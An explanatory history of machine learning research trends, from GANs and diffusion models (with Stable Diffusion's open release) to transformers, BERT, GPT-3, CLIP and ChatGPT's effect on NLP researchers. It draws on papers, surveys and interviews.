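Deep learning's first big successes, including AlexNet, were networks that label their inputs. Networks that generate images lagged behind, partly because many of them depended on probability calculations that nobody could do exactly. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, which avoids those calculations. GANs and their descendants came to produce the best images, until diffusion models overtook them in 2021.

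### How a GAN learns

A GAN's generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$, and its second network, the discriminator $D$, outputs the probability that an image is real. Training pushes the two networks in opposite directions on one objective:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real image drawn from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, $p_z$ is the distribution of the random numbers, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is high when $D$ gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated images a probability near 0. Each round of training first adjusts $D$ to raise $V$, then adjusts $G$ to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared $D$ to police and $G$ to counterfeiters, who both get better by competing.

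Early in training, the generator's images are so bad that $D$ rejects them with near certainty. The second term of the formula is then almost flat, which gives $G$ very little to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point but gives a much stronger signal early on. Researchers call this version the non-saturating GAN.

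Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that $G$ would eventually reproduce the distribution of real images exactly, and that $D$ would then output ½ for every image. The proof assumes that both networks can represent any function and that $D$ reaches its optimum after every step, but real networks meet neither condition. Training an ordinary network reduces a fixed error function. In a GAN, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, each network's error also depends on the other's parameters, which it cannot control. Every update to one network therefore changes the other's error function, and training may never converge. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) gave the networks separate learning rates and proved that they then converge, though only to a point where neither can improve by a small change.

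The other notorious problem is mode collapse. For a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the image that the discriminator gives the highest probability of being real. If $G$ trains too long without updates to $D$, it can turn many different values of $z$ into the same picture, so a GAN trained on animals might produce one convincing spaniel over and over.

### Many variants and one fair test

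Researchers responded with many new versions. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019), a survey whose search ran to June 2020, found 463 papers on the subject, with more each year from 2014 to 2019. Many of these versions changed the objective. The Wasserstein GAN, for example, lets the discriminator output any number instead of a probability, and a later version adds a penalty that keeps this output from changing too steeply. In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), Kurach, Lucic and colleagues called training "notoriously challenging" and complained of a "plethora" of proposed fixes.

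It was hard to tell which fixes worked. A generated image has no correct label to check, and a GAN does not reveal how probable it considers a given image, so the usual statistical tests were unavailable. The paper on separate learning rates supplied what became the standard score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, a researcher feeds real and generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records the activity of one of its layers as a list of numbers for each image. FID then compares the averages and the spread of the two sets:

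$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the averages for real and generated images. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ measure how much the numbers vary and how they vary together for each set of images, and $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and a generator can score badly because its images look wrong or because they lack variety.

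In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tested the measure on real photographs and found that the score got much worse when they left some classes out of one set. The measure has a serious flaw, however, because a program that just reproduced its training images would score extremely well.

Lucic and colleagues then used FID to compare seven kinds of GAN on four datasets of small images. They gave the models nearly identical architectures, tried 100 random combinations of settings for each, and retrained each model with its best settings 50 times from different random starting weights. Repeating all their experiments would take one GPU almost seven years. The settings mattered so much that a supposedly worse GAN could beat a better one if it had a much larger tuning budget. They found no evidence that any of the newer algorithms consistently outperformed the non-saturating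 GAN of 2014.

Their averages differ more than that conclusion suggests. On photographs of celebrity faces, the Wasserstein GAN with the penalty scored 30.0 and the 2014 version 55.0. On handwritten digits, the newer model scored 20.3 and the 2014 version 6.8. The plain Wasserstein GAN had a better average than the 2014 version on all four datasets, though sometimes only slightly. So some of the changes probably helped, but much of the apparent progress may have come from more careful tuning. The test used only one modest architecture, and Lucic and colleagues accept that larger networks might reveal bigger differences.

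### How a diffusion model learns

Diffusion models date from 2015, a year after GANs, but attracted little interest at first. When Ho, Jain and Abbeel took them up in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), they knew of no demonstration that such models could produce high-quality images.

Training starts by damaging a real image $x_0$ with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

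Here $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size as the image, and $t$ is a step between 1 and $T$, which Ho and colleagues set to 1,000. The number $\bar\alpha_t$, which controls how much of the image remains, is the product of $\alpha_s = 1-\beta_s$ over all steps $s$ up to $t$, where $\beta_s$ is the small amount of noise added at step $s$. Ho and colleagues raised $\beta_s$ gradually from 0.0001 to 0.02, so by the last step the original image has a weight of less than 1%. The formula gives the noisy image at any step directly, so training does not have to add the noise one step at a time.

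The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, receives the noisy image and the step number and has to predict the noise. Its objective is the average squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards, applying this rule at each step:

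$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t w$$

The rule removes a little of the predicted noise and then, at every step except the last, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise $w$, scaled by $\sigma_t$.

Training a network to remove noise avoids the two main problems with GANs. There is only one network, and its target for each example is the noise that the program has just added, which does not depend on how training is going. The network also has to remove noise from every kind of picture in the dataset, so it cannot lower its error by concentrating on one kind. However, generating images is slower. A GAN makes an image in one pass through the network, whereas the model of Ho and colleagues needed 1,000.

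On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, their model scored an FID of 3.17 (lower is better), just ahead of the 3.26 they list for a version of StyleGAN2, a leading GAN. That score came from a simpler training objective than theory had suggested. The same model scored 13.51 when trained with the more complicated objective, which weights the steps differently. The simpler objective puts less weight on images that are already almost clean, so training concentrates on harder ones.

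### The 2021 comparison with GANs

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and GANs still led on larger and more varied pictures. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol of OpenAI suspected that GANs led because researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures and because GANs could trade some variety for more convincing images. They set out to give diffusion models both advantages.

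They first tested changes to the network one at a time and kept those that helped. Then they added classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, estimates the probability $p(y\mid x_t)$ that a partly cleaned image $x_t$ belongs to the desired class $y$. At each step, the program shifts the image in the direction that raises this probability, by an amount that depends on a chosen scale $s$. A higher $s$ makes the images more typical of the class but less varied.

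The table shows their results for ImageNet pictures 256 pixels wide. Precision is the proportion of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the proportion of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, the best GAN on this task | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion without guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
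| Diffusion with guidance, 250 steps | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion with guidance, 25 steps | 5.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

In this comparison, diffusion lost to BigGAN-deep until guidance let it trade variety for quality, as the GAN could. Even with guidance, diffusion had lower precision, and Dhariwal and Nichol judged the two models' pictures to be similar in visual quality. Diffusion's main advantage was variety. Its pictures included close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos, and tench without a person holding the fish. On photographs of bedrooms, horses and cats, diffusion beat the GANs without guidance.

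As with ImageNet classification, the result depended partly on what the score measured. A user who wanted one good picture quickly might still have preferred the GAN. GANs had also not reached their limit, at least on this kind of test. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that StyleGAN-XL, a GAN with 166 million parameters, did about as well as a diffusion model with 675 million and generated images faster.

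But the 2021 result did attract researchers. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* (2022), which uses diffusion to design mechanical structures and adapts Dhariwal and Nichol's title, attributes the recent attention to diffusion models to their paper. It lists work that had already used diffusion to edit images, outline objects and generate pictures from text.

### Stable Diffusion and the released weights

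Diffusion models still needed more computing power than most researchers had. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that training one of Dhariwal and Nichol's strongest models could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a GPU common in research at the time. Generating 50,000 test images took about five days on a newer GPU. Much of this computation went into fine detail that people barely notice.

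Rombach and colleagues ran the diffusion model on compressed images. An autoencoder learns to shrink an image to a much smaller grid of numbers and to rebuild the image from that grid. The diffusion model adds and removes noise on the small grid, and the autoencoder turns the result back into a full-size picture. An attention mechanism lets a text description influence every step of noise removal. The design kept part of the GAN approach, since Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly against a discriminator, which kept the rebuilt pictures from looking blurry.

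Stable Diffusion was a larger project based on this method. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Rombach and Patrick Esser of the company Runway led the work, and training took about a month on a cluster of 4,000 A100 GPUs. The model ran on a consumer graphics card and produced a picture in a few seconds. More than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day before the public could download it.

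ActuIA reported that Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion to about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022 and released it to the public on 22 August. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gave the memory requirement as 6.9 gigabytes, and the licence allowed commercial use. OpenAI's DALL-E had similar abilities, but users could not download it. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that with Stable Diffusion, "they released the whole thing".

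### How much research moved

Khanbayov and Kurban's conference data contain almost no diffusion papers before 2021. The table shows their counts from 2021 onward beside the shares Lin found by matching words in abstracts.

| Year | Diffusion papers at five conferences | All papers | Share | Lin's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 128 | 8,733 | 1.5% | not given |
| 2023 | 757 | 12,121 | 6.2% | 8.0% |
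| 2024 | 1,696 | 14,399 | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| 2025 | 2,101 | 19,800 | 10.6% | 19.2% |

Both studies show a steep rise up to 2024. Lin's figures are higher, probably because a paper can mention diffusion in its abstract without listing it as a keyword, and because Lin leaves out ACL, where few people work on images.

Khanbayov and Kurban counted 405 more diffusion papers in 2025 than in 2024, but the total number of conference papers grew faster, so diffusion's share fell. ACL's rapid growth explains part of the drop. But even if none of the diffusion papers were published at ACL, the share at the other four conferences still fell from 14.6% to 13.8%.

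Lin's data show an increase mostly because the NeurIPS papers are missing. In 2024 only 11.6% of NeurIPS abstracts concerned diffusion, which lowered that year's overall share. Without NeurIPS, Lin's share for 2024 would have been about 18%, close to the 19.2% for 2025. *Paper Espresso*, using papers that readers upvoted, also finds diffusion's share falling while the number of papers grows. The move to diffusion was probably mostly over by 2025, although the number of diffusion papers was still growing.

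GANs are missing from Khanbayov and Kurban's 20 highest-ranked topics for 2017 to 2025, but none of these studies tracked individual authors, so their counts don't show how many diffusion researchers used to work on GANs. Many of the newcomers to diffusion may have been students, or people who had never worked on image generation.

### Scores, stable training or open weights

The 128 papers from 2022 cannot have been a response to Stable Diffusion. It was released in August of that year, three months after submissions closed for NeurIPS, the last of the five conferences to meet in 2022. Better scores are the most likely reason for this first wave, and the pretrained models that Rombach and colleagues had put online with their paper may have helped.

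All five conferences in 2023 had deadlines after the release, and the share of diffusion papers quadrupled that year. Open weights may have caused most of this growth, but other things could also explain it. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen also came out in 2022 and impressed people, though neither was open, and the field was already growing quickly and might have kept growing anyway.

The content of the papers is better evidence for the role of open weights. *Paper Espresso* tracks the terms used in diffusion papers from May 2023 onward. Prominent early terms included Stable Diffusion and ControlNet, an add-on that lets users steer the model with a sketch or a pose. Lin finds diffusion research concentrating on control, speed and distillation (training a faster model to imitate a slower one). Much of this work starts from a model that somebody else has paid to train.

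Some earlier image generators also had open weights. Kurach and colleagues had published pretrained GANs in 2018, and Dhariwal and Nichol had downloaded BigGAN-deep for a comparison. But BigGAN-deep could only generate images of the classes it had been trained on, while Stable Diffusion accepted any description, so researchers could adapt it to tasks its makers had not planned for. Its open weights probably mattered so much in 2022 because the model was also unusually general.

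Stable training probably helps explain why a model this general came from diffusion. A model meant to draw anything has to learn from extremely varied pictures, and Rombach and colleagues argued that GANs had mostly done well on data with limited variety, such as faces. *StudioGAN* (2022), a library that rebuilds 30 GANs from shared parts, offers some support, since StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 were harder to train than BigGAN when the classes of image differed widely. Stable training cannot explain the timing, however, because diffusion models had a fixed training target from the beginning and most researchers ignored them for five years.

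The scores seem to have started the move to diffusion models, and the release of Stable Diffusion's weights probably made it as large as it was. No one knows how much of the 2023 growth would have happened without Stable Diffusion.

### Two smaller replacements

Researchers also switched methods within narrower subjects during these years, such as from neural radiance fields (NeRFs) to Gaussian splatting for rendering 3D scenes. A NeRF is a network trained on photographs of a single scene. It outputs a colour and a density for a given point in space and viewing direction, and the program has to query it many times for every pixel. Gaussian splatting instead stores the scene as a large collection of soft coloured blobs, which a GPU can project onto the screen much faster.

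At CVPR, Khanbayov and Kurban's count of NeRF papers peaked at 31 in 2023. Gaussian splatting appeared in 2024 and reached about 38 papers in 2025. Each figure is about 1.3% of that year's CVPR papers. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest in one place that NeRF researchers moved partly to diffusion, and in another that Gaussian splatting replaced NeRFs. The second explanation fits Lin's data better, because the overall share of 3D work stayed steady while the work within it shifted from NeRFs to splatting. But the counts are small and cover only papers with those exact labels.

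The second replacement took place inside diffusion models. Ho and colleagues, Dhariwal and Nichol, and Rombach and colleagues all used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry detail across. Later models often use a diffusion transformer (DiT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them by attention. In *Paper Espresso*'s data on diffusion papers, mentions of Stable Diffusion and ControlNet decline while mentions of DiT and flow matching, a related training method, increase. Khanbayov and Kurban count one paper on flow matching in 2023, 30 in 2024 and 118 in 2025.

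Changing the network was a much smaller step than switching from GANs to diffusion. The diffusion objective requires only a network that takes a noisy image and a step number and predicts the noise, so a researcher could replace the U-Net with a transformer and keep the objective, the training images and the procedure for generating pictures.

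## Transformers and pretraining bring language to the centre, 2017 to 2022

Deep learning first became prominent through work on images, and as late as 2020 many machine learning researchers saw language as a specialism. For the essay *Against Monodomainism*, Naomi Saphra searched the ICML 2020 papers with Google Scholar and found 541 that cited the vision conference CVPR, but only 169 that cited the Association for Computational Linguistics or any of its conferences. MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits, appeared in 264 papers, and two standard text datasets appeared in 16 between them. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that "machine learning" then mostly meant computer vision, while language counted as an application.

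The search covers one general conference, while most researchers in natural language processing (NLP) published at NLP conferences. It therefore measures how far language was from the centre of machine learning, not how many people worked on it. But NLP had already produced the architecture and training method that would soon move language to the centre.

### The transformer

Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates a running summary after each token. Each update depends on the previous summary, so a GPU cannot process a whole sentence at once.

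Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. Their transformer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. Stacking these lists into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ scores how well each token's query matches every token's key. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's output is the average of all the tokens' values, using those weights. In "Maria lent Tom the ladder because he had none", the model can learn to give "Tom" a high weight when it processes "he". Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Attention alone ignores word order, so the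 model also adds information about its position to each token.

For a sentence of $n$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers, a recurrent layer needs about $nd^2$ operations in $n$ consecutive steps. An attention layer needs about $n^2d$ operations, and the number of consecutive steps does not grow with the length of the sentence. With 50 tokens and $d = 512$, that is roughly 13 million operations for the recurrent layer and 1.3 million for attention. Attention needs more operations than recurrence when a text is longer than $d$ tokens, because it compares every pair of tokens.

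The transformer suited the chips that researchers already had. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. On English-to-French translation, it scored 41.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, scored 41.3 and used about fifty times as much computation.

Researchers took up the transformer more slowly than they had AlexNet. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers, several of whom remembered being unimpressed. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin found the paper "sort of interesting", and Thomas McCoy of Yale recalled a research team dismissing transformers as "just a flash in the pan". One likely reason is that the main results were all on translation, so researchers working on other problems could not tell from them whether to switch.

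### BERT and pretraining

For years, NLP researchers had pretrained lists of numbers to represent single words, then fed them into a network designed for one task. Vision researchers went further and adapted whole networks pretrained on ImageNet. People had to label ImageNet's pictures, but predicting missing words in text needs no human labels because the text already contains the answers.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used this to train a transformer at Google. They selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. If $M$ is the set of selected positions, $x_i$ the original token at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}$ the altered text, the model with parameters $\theta$ minimises

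$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid\tilde{x})$$

In a second exercise, the model had to predict whether one passage really followed another. To adapt the model to a task such as answering questions, a researcher adds one output layer and trains all the parameters a little further on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Pretraining the larger version on 3.3 billion words took four days on 64 of Google's specialised chips. Starting from that pretrained model, a researcher could reproduce each of the paper's results in a few hours on one GPU.

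BERT set new records on eleven tasks. The table shows scores out of 100 on three of them, and includes OpenAI's GPT, a transformer released a few months earlier that processes text only from left to right.

| Task | Labelled examples | Best before GPT | GPT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow logically from another? (MNLI) | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
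| Logical inference, small dataset (RTE) | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 70.1 |

The gains on the two smaller datasets best explain why people moved. Deep learning's need for labelled data had been a good reason to stay with support vector machines and other kinds of models. Once one company had paid for BERT's general training, everybody else could manage with a few thousand labelled examples, at least if their texts were reasonably like books and Wikipedia.

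Google put BERT's code and trained models online, and this time researchers reacted quickly. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that people dropped many projects when BERT came out. Anna Rogers, then a postdoctoral researcher, remembered a group discussion that concluded, "we will just have to work on BERT because that's what's trending." The blog post *ACL 2021 Highlights* summed up the conference under the heading "NLP is all about pre-trained Transformers".

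### GPT-2 and GPT-3

BERT still needed a separate fine-tuned copy for every task. OpenAI's GPT models instead learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, and a prompt can turn almost any language task into text for the model to continue. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-2 demonstrated the potential of using one model for several tasks without updating it. But the results were often poor. GPT-2 answered only 4% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

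In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried the same approach with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. A user describes the task in ordinary language and can add worked examples, typically 10 to 100, without changing the model's parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with instructions alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score was higher than those of fine-tuned models that also answered without looking anything up.

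GPT-3 did worse on some tests of logical inference and reading comprehension. Its training data came largely from the web and included parts of some tests. Brown and colleagues searched for this overlap and flagged scores they thought it might have inflated. They also trained seven smaller versions and found that the benefit of including examples in the prompt tended to grow with the size of the model, which gave other laboratories a reason to build larger ones.

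The breadth of GPT-3's abilities shocked researchers who had spent their careers on separate tasks. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on former students' dissertation topics and thought that five years of a student's work might now take a month. But OpenAI kept the model private and charged for access. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, recalled that NLP researchers frowned on papers mainly about GPT-3, and some derided such work as "API science" because nobody could reproduce it. Although GPT-3 changed what researchers expected from language models, they could not examine its internals as they could BERT's.

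### From language into vision

Researchers who changed subject used to have to learn another architecture and find another labelled dataset. Stanford CRFM's *Are Universal Self-Supervised Learning Algorithms Within Reach?* (2022) notes that researchers tended to favour speech, text and images because other people had already done most of the labelling there. Pretraining reduced the need for labels, and transformers let researchers reuse more of their skills in a new subject.

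The Vision Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, cuts an image into small square patches and treats them much like the words of a sentence. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, so it has to learn more from data and benefits especially from pretraining on a very large collection of images.

OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, replaced labels with captions. It has one network for images and another for text, and trains them on pairs collected from the web. If $u_i$ is the list of numbers for image $i$ and $v_j$ the list for caption $j$, the probability that they belong together is

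$$p(j\mid i) = \frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(u_i\cdot v_k/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and $\tau$ controls how sharply the model chooses between them. Training raises this probability for the true pairs, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to images. To classify a picture afterwards, a user writes a short description of each possible class and picks the best match. As with GPT-3, a new task needs only new words. CLIP heads the list of much-cited ICML papers on the web page *International Conference on Machine Learning*, with 43,062 citations, nearly twice as many as the next.

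*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) reports that by early 2022 transformers held the top five places on ImageNet and also led in speech recognition and in finding and outlining objects in pictures. As transformers spread to these fields, many researchers switched to language, drawn by growing excitement about models such as GPT-3, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe.

### Cycles, benchmarks and shared software

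Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 NLP researchers about how their field changes direction. They chose people from different career stages, institutions and research areas, and asked them to recommend others. About 69% worked in universities and the rest in industry, and most were at Western institutions. All had at least three publications, so the study excludes beginners and people who left the field early. The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023, and the release of ChatGPT at the start of that period probably affected how some participants remembered earlier events.

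The interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years, in which researchers rush to apply the method from an important paper to one task after another. One researcher who had worked in vision compared the rush after BERT to the one after AlexNet, when every other paper seemed to adapt an ImageNet network to a new dataset. Most interviewees considered this work low status, but it was quick, likely to succeed and well cited. It also showed that some obvious ideas did not work.

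Eventually the easy applications run out and scores stop rising sharply, until another breakthrough starts a new rush. Some interviewees saw this phase as stagnation. Others preferred it because people then study the method's flaws, its biases and how it works inside. Interviewees also disagreed about which phase ever-larger models belonged to. Some thought scaling up was a reliable recipe that required little thought, while a minority said it took difficult engineering and produced surprises.

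Each rush seemed to leave the field more concentrated than the last. The cycle does not explain this, but benchmarks partly do. Interviewees found that reviewers still accepted a better score more readily than any other result. Pretrained models improved scores so quickly that new benchmarks lasted only a few years or even months, whereas researchers had spent about 20 years getting better at labelling parts of speech.

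Software also played a part. Gururaja and colleagues adapt Hooker's hardware lottery to describe a software lottery, in which methods spread because the available tools make them easy to use. One interviewee's group had once spent about 90% of its time reimplementing other people's methods from their papers. PyTorch and similar packages reduced this work, and Hugging Face then made it simple to download a pretrained model. Interviewees reported that new students needed a few weeks to get started instead of six months.

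In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year. No earlier method had been cited so widely, although a citation does not prove that someone used the model.

Shared software makes unusual ideas relatively harder to try, since anyone who wants to test one has to build what everyone else downloads. It also hides mistakes. One interviewee discovered an hour before a deadline that the students on a paper had used two different programs to split text into tokens, and the group submitted the paper anyway.

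The order of events suggests that software reinforced the move to pretrained transformers more than it started it. PyTorch supported many kinds of network, and interviewees said that researchers converged on a few specific models after BERT had won on the benchmarks.

### What NLP researchers thought in 2022

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report a survey from May and June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT was released. They called it the NLP Community Metasurvey because it asked people for their own opinions and for predictions of everyone else's. The results cover only the 327 of 480 respondents who had written at least two recent papers at ACL venues, about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who met that criterion.

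| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on related sciences, such as sociolinguistics | 82% | 53% |

Of the respondents, 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited work of the next ten years, and 74% thought private firms had too much influence on the field. Those who thought firms had too much influence also tended to think the field focused too much on scale. Half of respondents believed that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, which transformers lack. Thirty percent expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, with funding and jobs falling by at least half.

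The sample leans toward American academics. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, and 73% of respondents worked in universities. Academics were much more likely than people in industry to object to company influence (82% against 58%). Still, academics write much of the public literature, and their answers make it hard to argue that the field moved to large pretrained models because most of its members believed in scale.

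Researchers may have moved to pretrained models partly because they thought their colleagues believed in scaling. Michael and colleagues point out that junior researchers may avoid a subject they consider important if they expect reviewers not to value it. When people overestimate their reviewers' enthusiasm for scale by 30 percentage points, a field can move further toward it than its members would like. But the statement about scaling was extreme, so someone could reject it and still reasonably think that fine-tuning BERT was the best plan for their next paper.

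Liam Dugan, a doctoral student who took the survey at that year's ACL conference, told Quanta Magazine that the people who expected scaling to lead to general intelligence had seemed "completely crazy" before ChatGPT came out.

### Should one architecture serve everything?

Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that using transformers for everything has practical benefits. A vision researcher can read a language paper, borrow a technique and work with people in another field without first learning a new kind of model. If the shared models are open, more people can use them and check them for bias or security flaws.

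They are less persuaded by the analogy with physics, where a theory that unifies many phenomena also helps to explain them. Transformers are not modelled on the brain, so their success on many tasks is weak evidence of a common basis for intelligence. A single large model may also contain many largely unrelated mechanisms, in which case understanding how it handles one task would reveal little about how it handles another. One model is also not necessarily simpler than several, because a model that covers more subjects usually has to be more complex.

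Fishman and Hancox-Li worry mainly about path dependence. Software, published results and practical intuition have built up around neural networks, so anyone trying to make a Bayesian method competitive at image classification would start far behind. They argue that people could find out whether another approach is better only by putting similar time and energy into it, and few have a reason to do so.

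Other sciences may suffer as well. Researchers in biology or economics gain confidence in a finding when different methods agree on it, and they lose that check if only one family of methods is good enough to use. When a model seems to work everywhere, researchers are also tempted to leave out subject experts. Power becomes more concentrated too, because whoever controls a general model has influence over every area where people use it.

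Some of the transformer's lead in vision came from engineering improvements that had little to do with attention. Convolutional networks became competitive again on large image datasets once researchers gave them the same improvements. Fishman and Hancox-Li treat this as a sign that fields can abandon methods for arbitrary reasons. It also illustrates the benefit they concede, because the improvements carried over from one architecture to another.

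Arguing against a single architecture for every problem is easier outside the standard benchmarks. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that in many problems involving satellite and aerial images, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, works better than a Vision Transformer. A researcher who learned only the tools that dominate leading conferences might never think to try a random forest.

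## ChatGPT and the movement into language models, 2022 to 2024

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free web chatbot built on a descendant of GPT-3. By 2024, leading computer science conferences were accepting more than three times as many LLM papers as in 2022, and many of the people writing about LLMs had never published on language before.

### What language researchers remember

Most of the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed remember ChatGPT's release as a shock. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. Thomas McCoy compared it to being scooped, but on entire types of research instead of the usual single project.

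Systems built for a single task were the most vulnerable to replacement by language models. Christopher Potts of Stanford used to work a lot on sentiment classification (deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion), and now finds that such questions have become peripheral. Liam Dugan saw older doctoral students abandon the direction of half-finished dissertations because anyone could now solve the problem with a language model.

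About a week after ChatGPT's release, researchers gathered for EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. Beltagy heard someone ask, "Is this going to be the last NLP conference?" Nazneen Rajani had just given a keynote there when Hugging Face dismissed part of its research team. The company told the rest to work either on pretraining models or on turning pretrained models into something like ChatGPT. Until then, they had mostly chosen their own subjects, so at least some researchers moved into LLMs because their employer told them to.

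Some doctoral students formed support groups. Dugan knew nobody who quit, but some students dragged their feet or became cynical. One of Ray Mooney's students thought about dropping out.

Public attention arrived at the same time. Emily Bender of the University of Washington counted only five workdays between January and June 2023 on which she had no contact with the media. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, who had spoken to a journalist perhaps once or twice before, appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes*. Pavlick thinks the attention changed the research, because success could now mean becoming known outside NLP, and researchers often gave preprints titles meant for journalists or Silicon Valley enthusiasts. This is direct testimony that publicity affected researchers, though it concerns how they presented their work more than how they chose it.

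At EMNLP in December 2023, Dugan saw a lot of work on prompting and evaluating language models, and felt that there were "more people there than good research ideas".

The interviewees were speaking more than two years later and knew what had happened since. They also disagreed. Chris Callison-Burch had been through the same experience with GPT-3 and felt prepared. Anna Rogers was not worried, because she did not think anyone had solved language.

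### The precedent of 2005

In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) argue that part of the field had already been through something similar. At a 2005 workshop on machine translation, Franz Och of Google showed a chart on which accuracy kept rising as the amount of training text grew, up to more than a trillion words. One of the paper's authors, who was there, remembers the audience realising within about a minute that years of research no longer mattered.

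Google's system relied on an n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it by counting how often such sequences occur. Its score $S$ rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training words $n$:

$$S(n) = a + b\log_2 n$$

Each doubling of the data added the same amount, $b$, so three more gains of that size required eight times as much text. This eventually helped smaller groups. Google had taken the lead by using text from the whole web, but it had to double its data for each further gain, while computers got cheaper for everyone. Academics shared software and pooled resources. In 2013 a university group with modest hardware convincingly won the annual contest for translation into English, mainly because of KenLM, an efficient program for building n-gram models.

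Saphra and colleagues conclude that today's gap between companies and universities need not be permanent either. But universities took eight years to catch up last time, longer than most doctorates, and the researchers acknowledge that the computing needs of LLMs have grown much faster than chips have improved. The universities' success was also brief, because neural networks swept the translation contests within the next few years, Google Translate switched to them in 2016, and research on the older statistical systems quickly faded.

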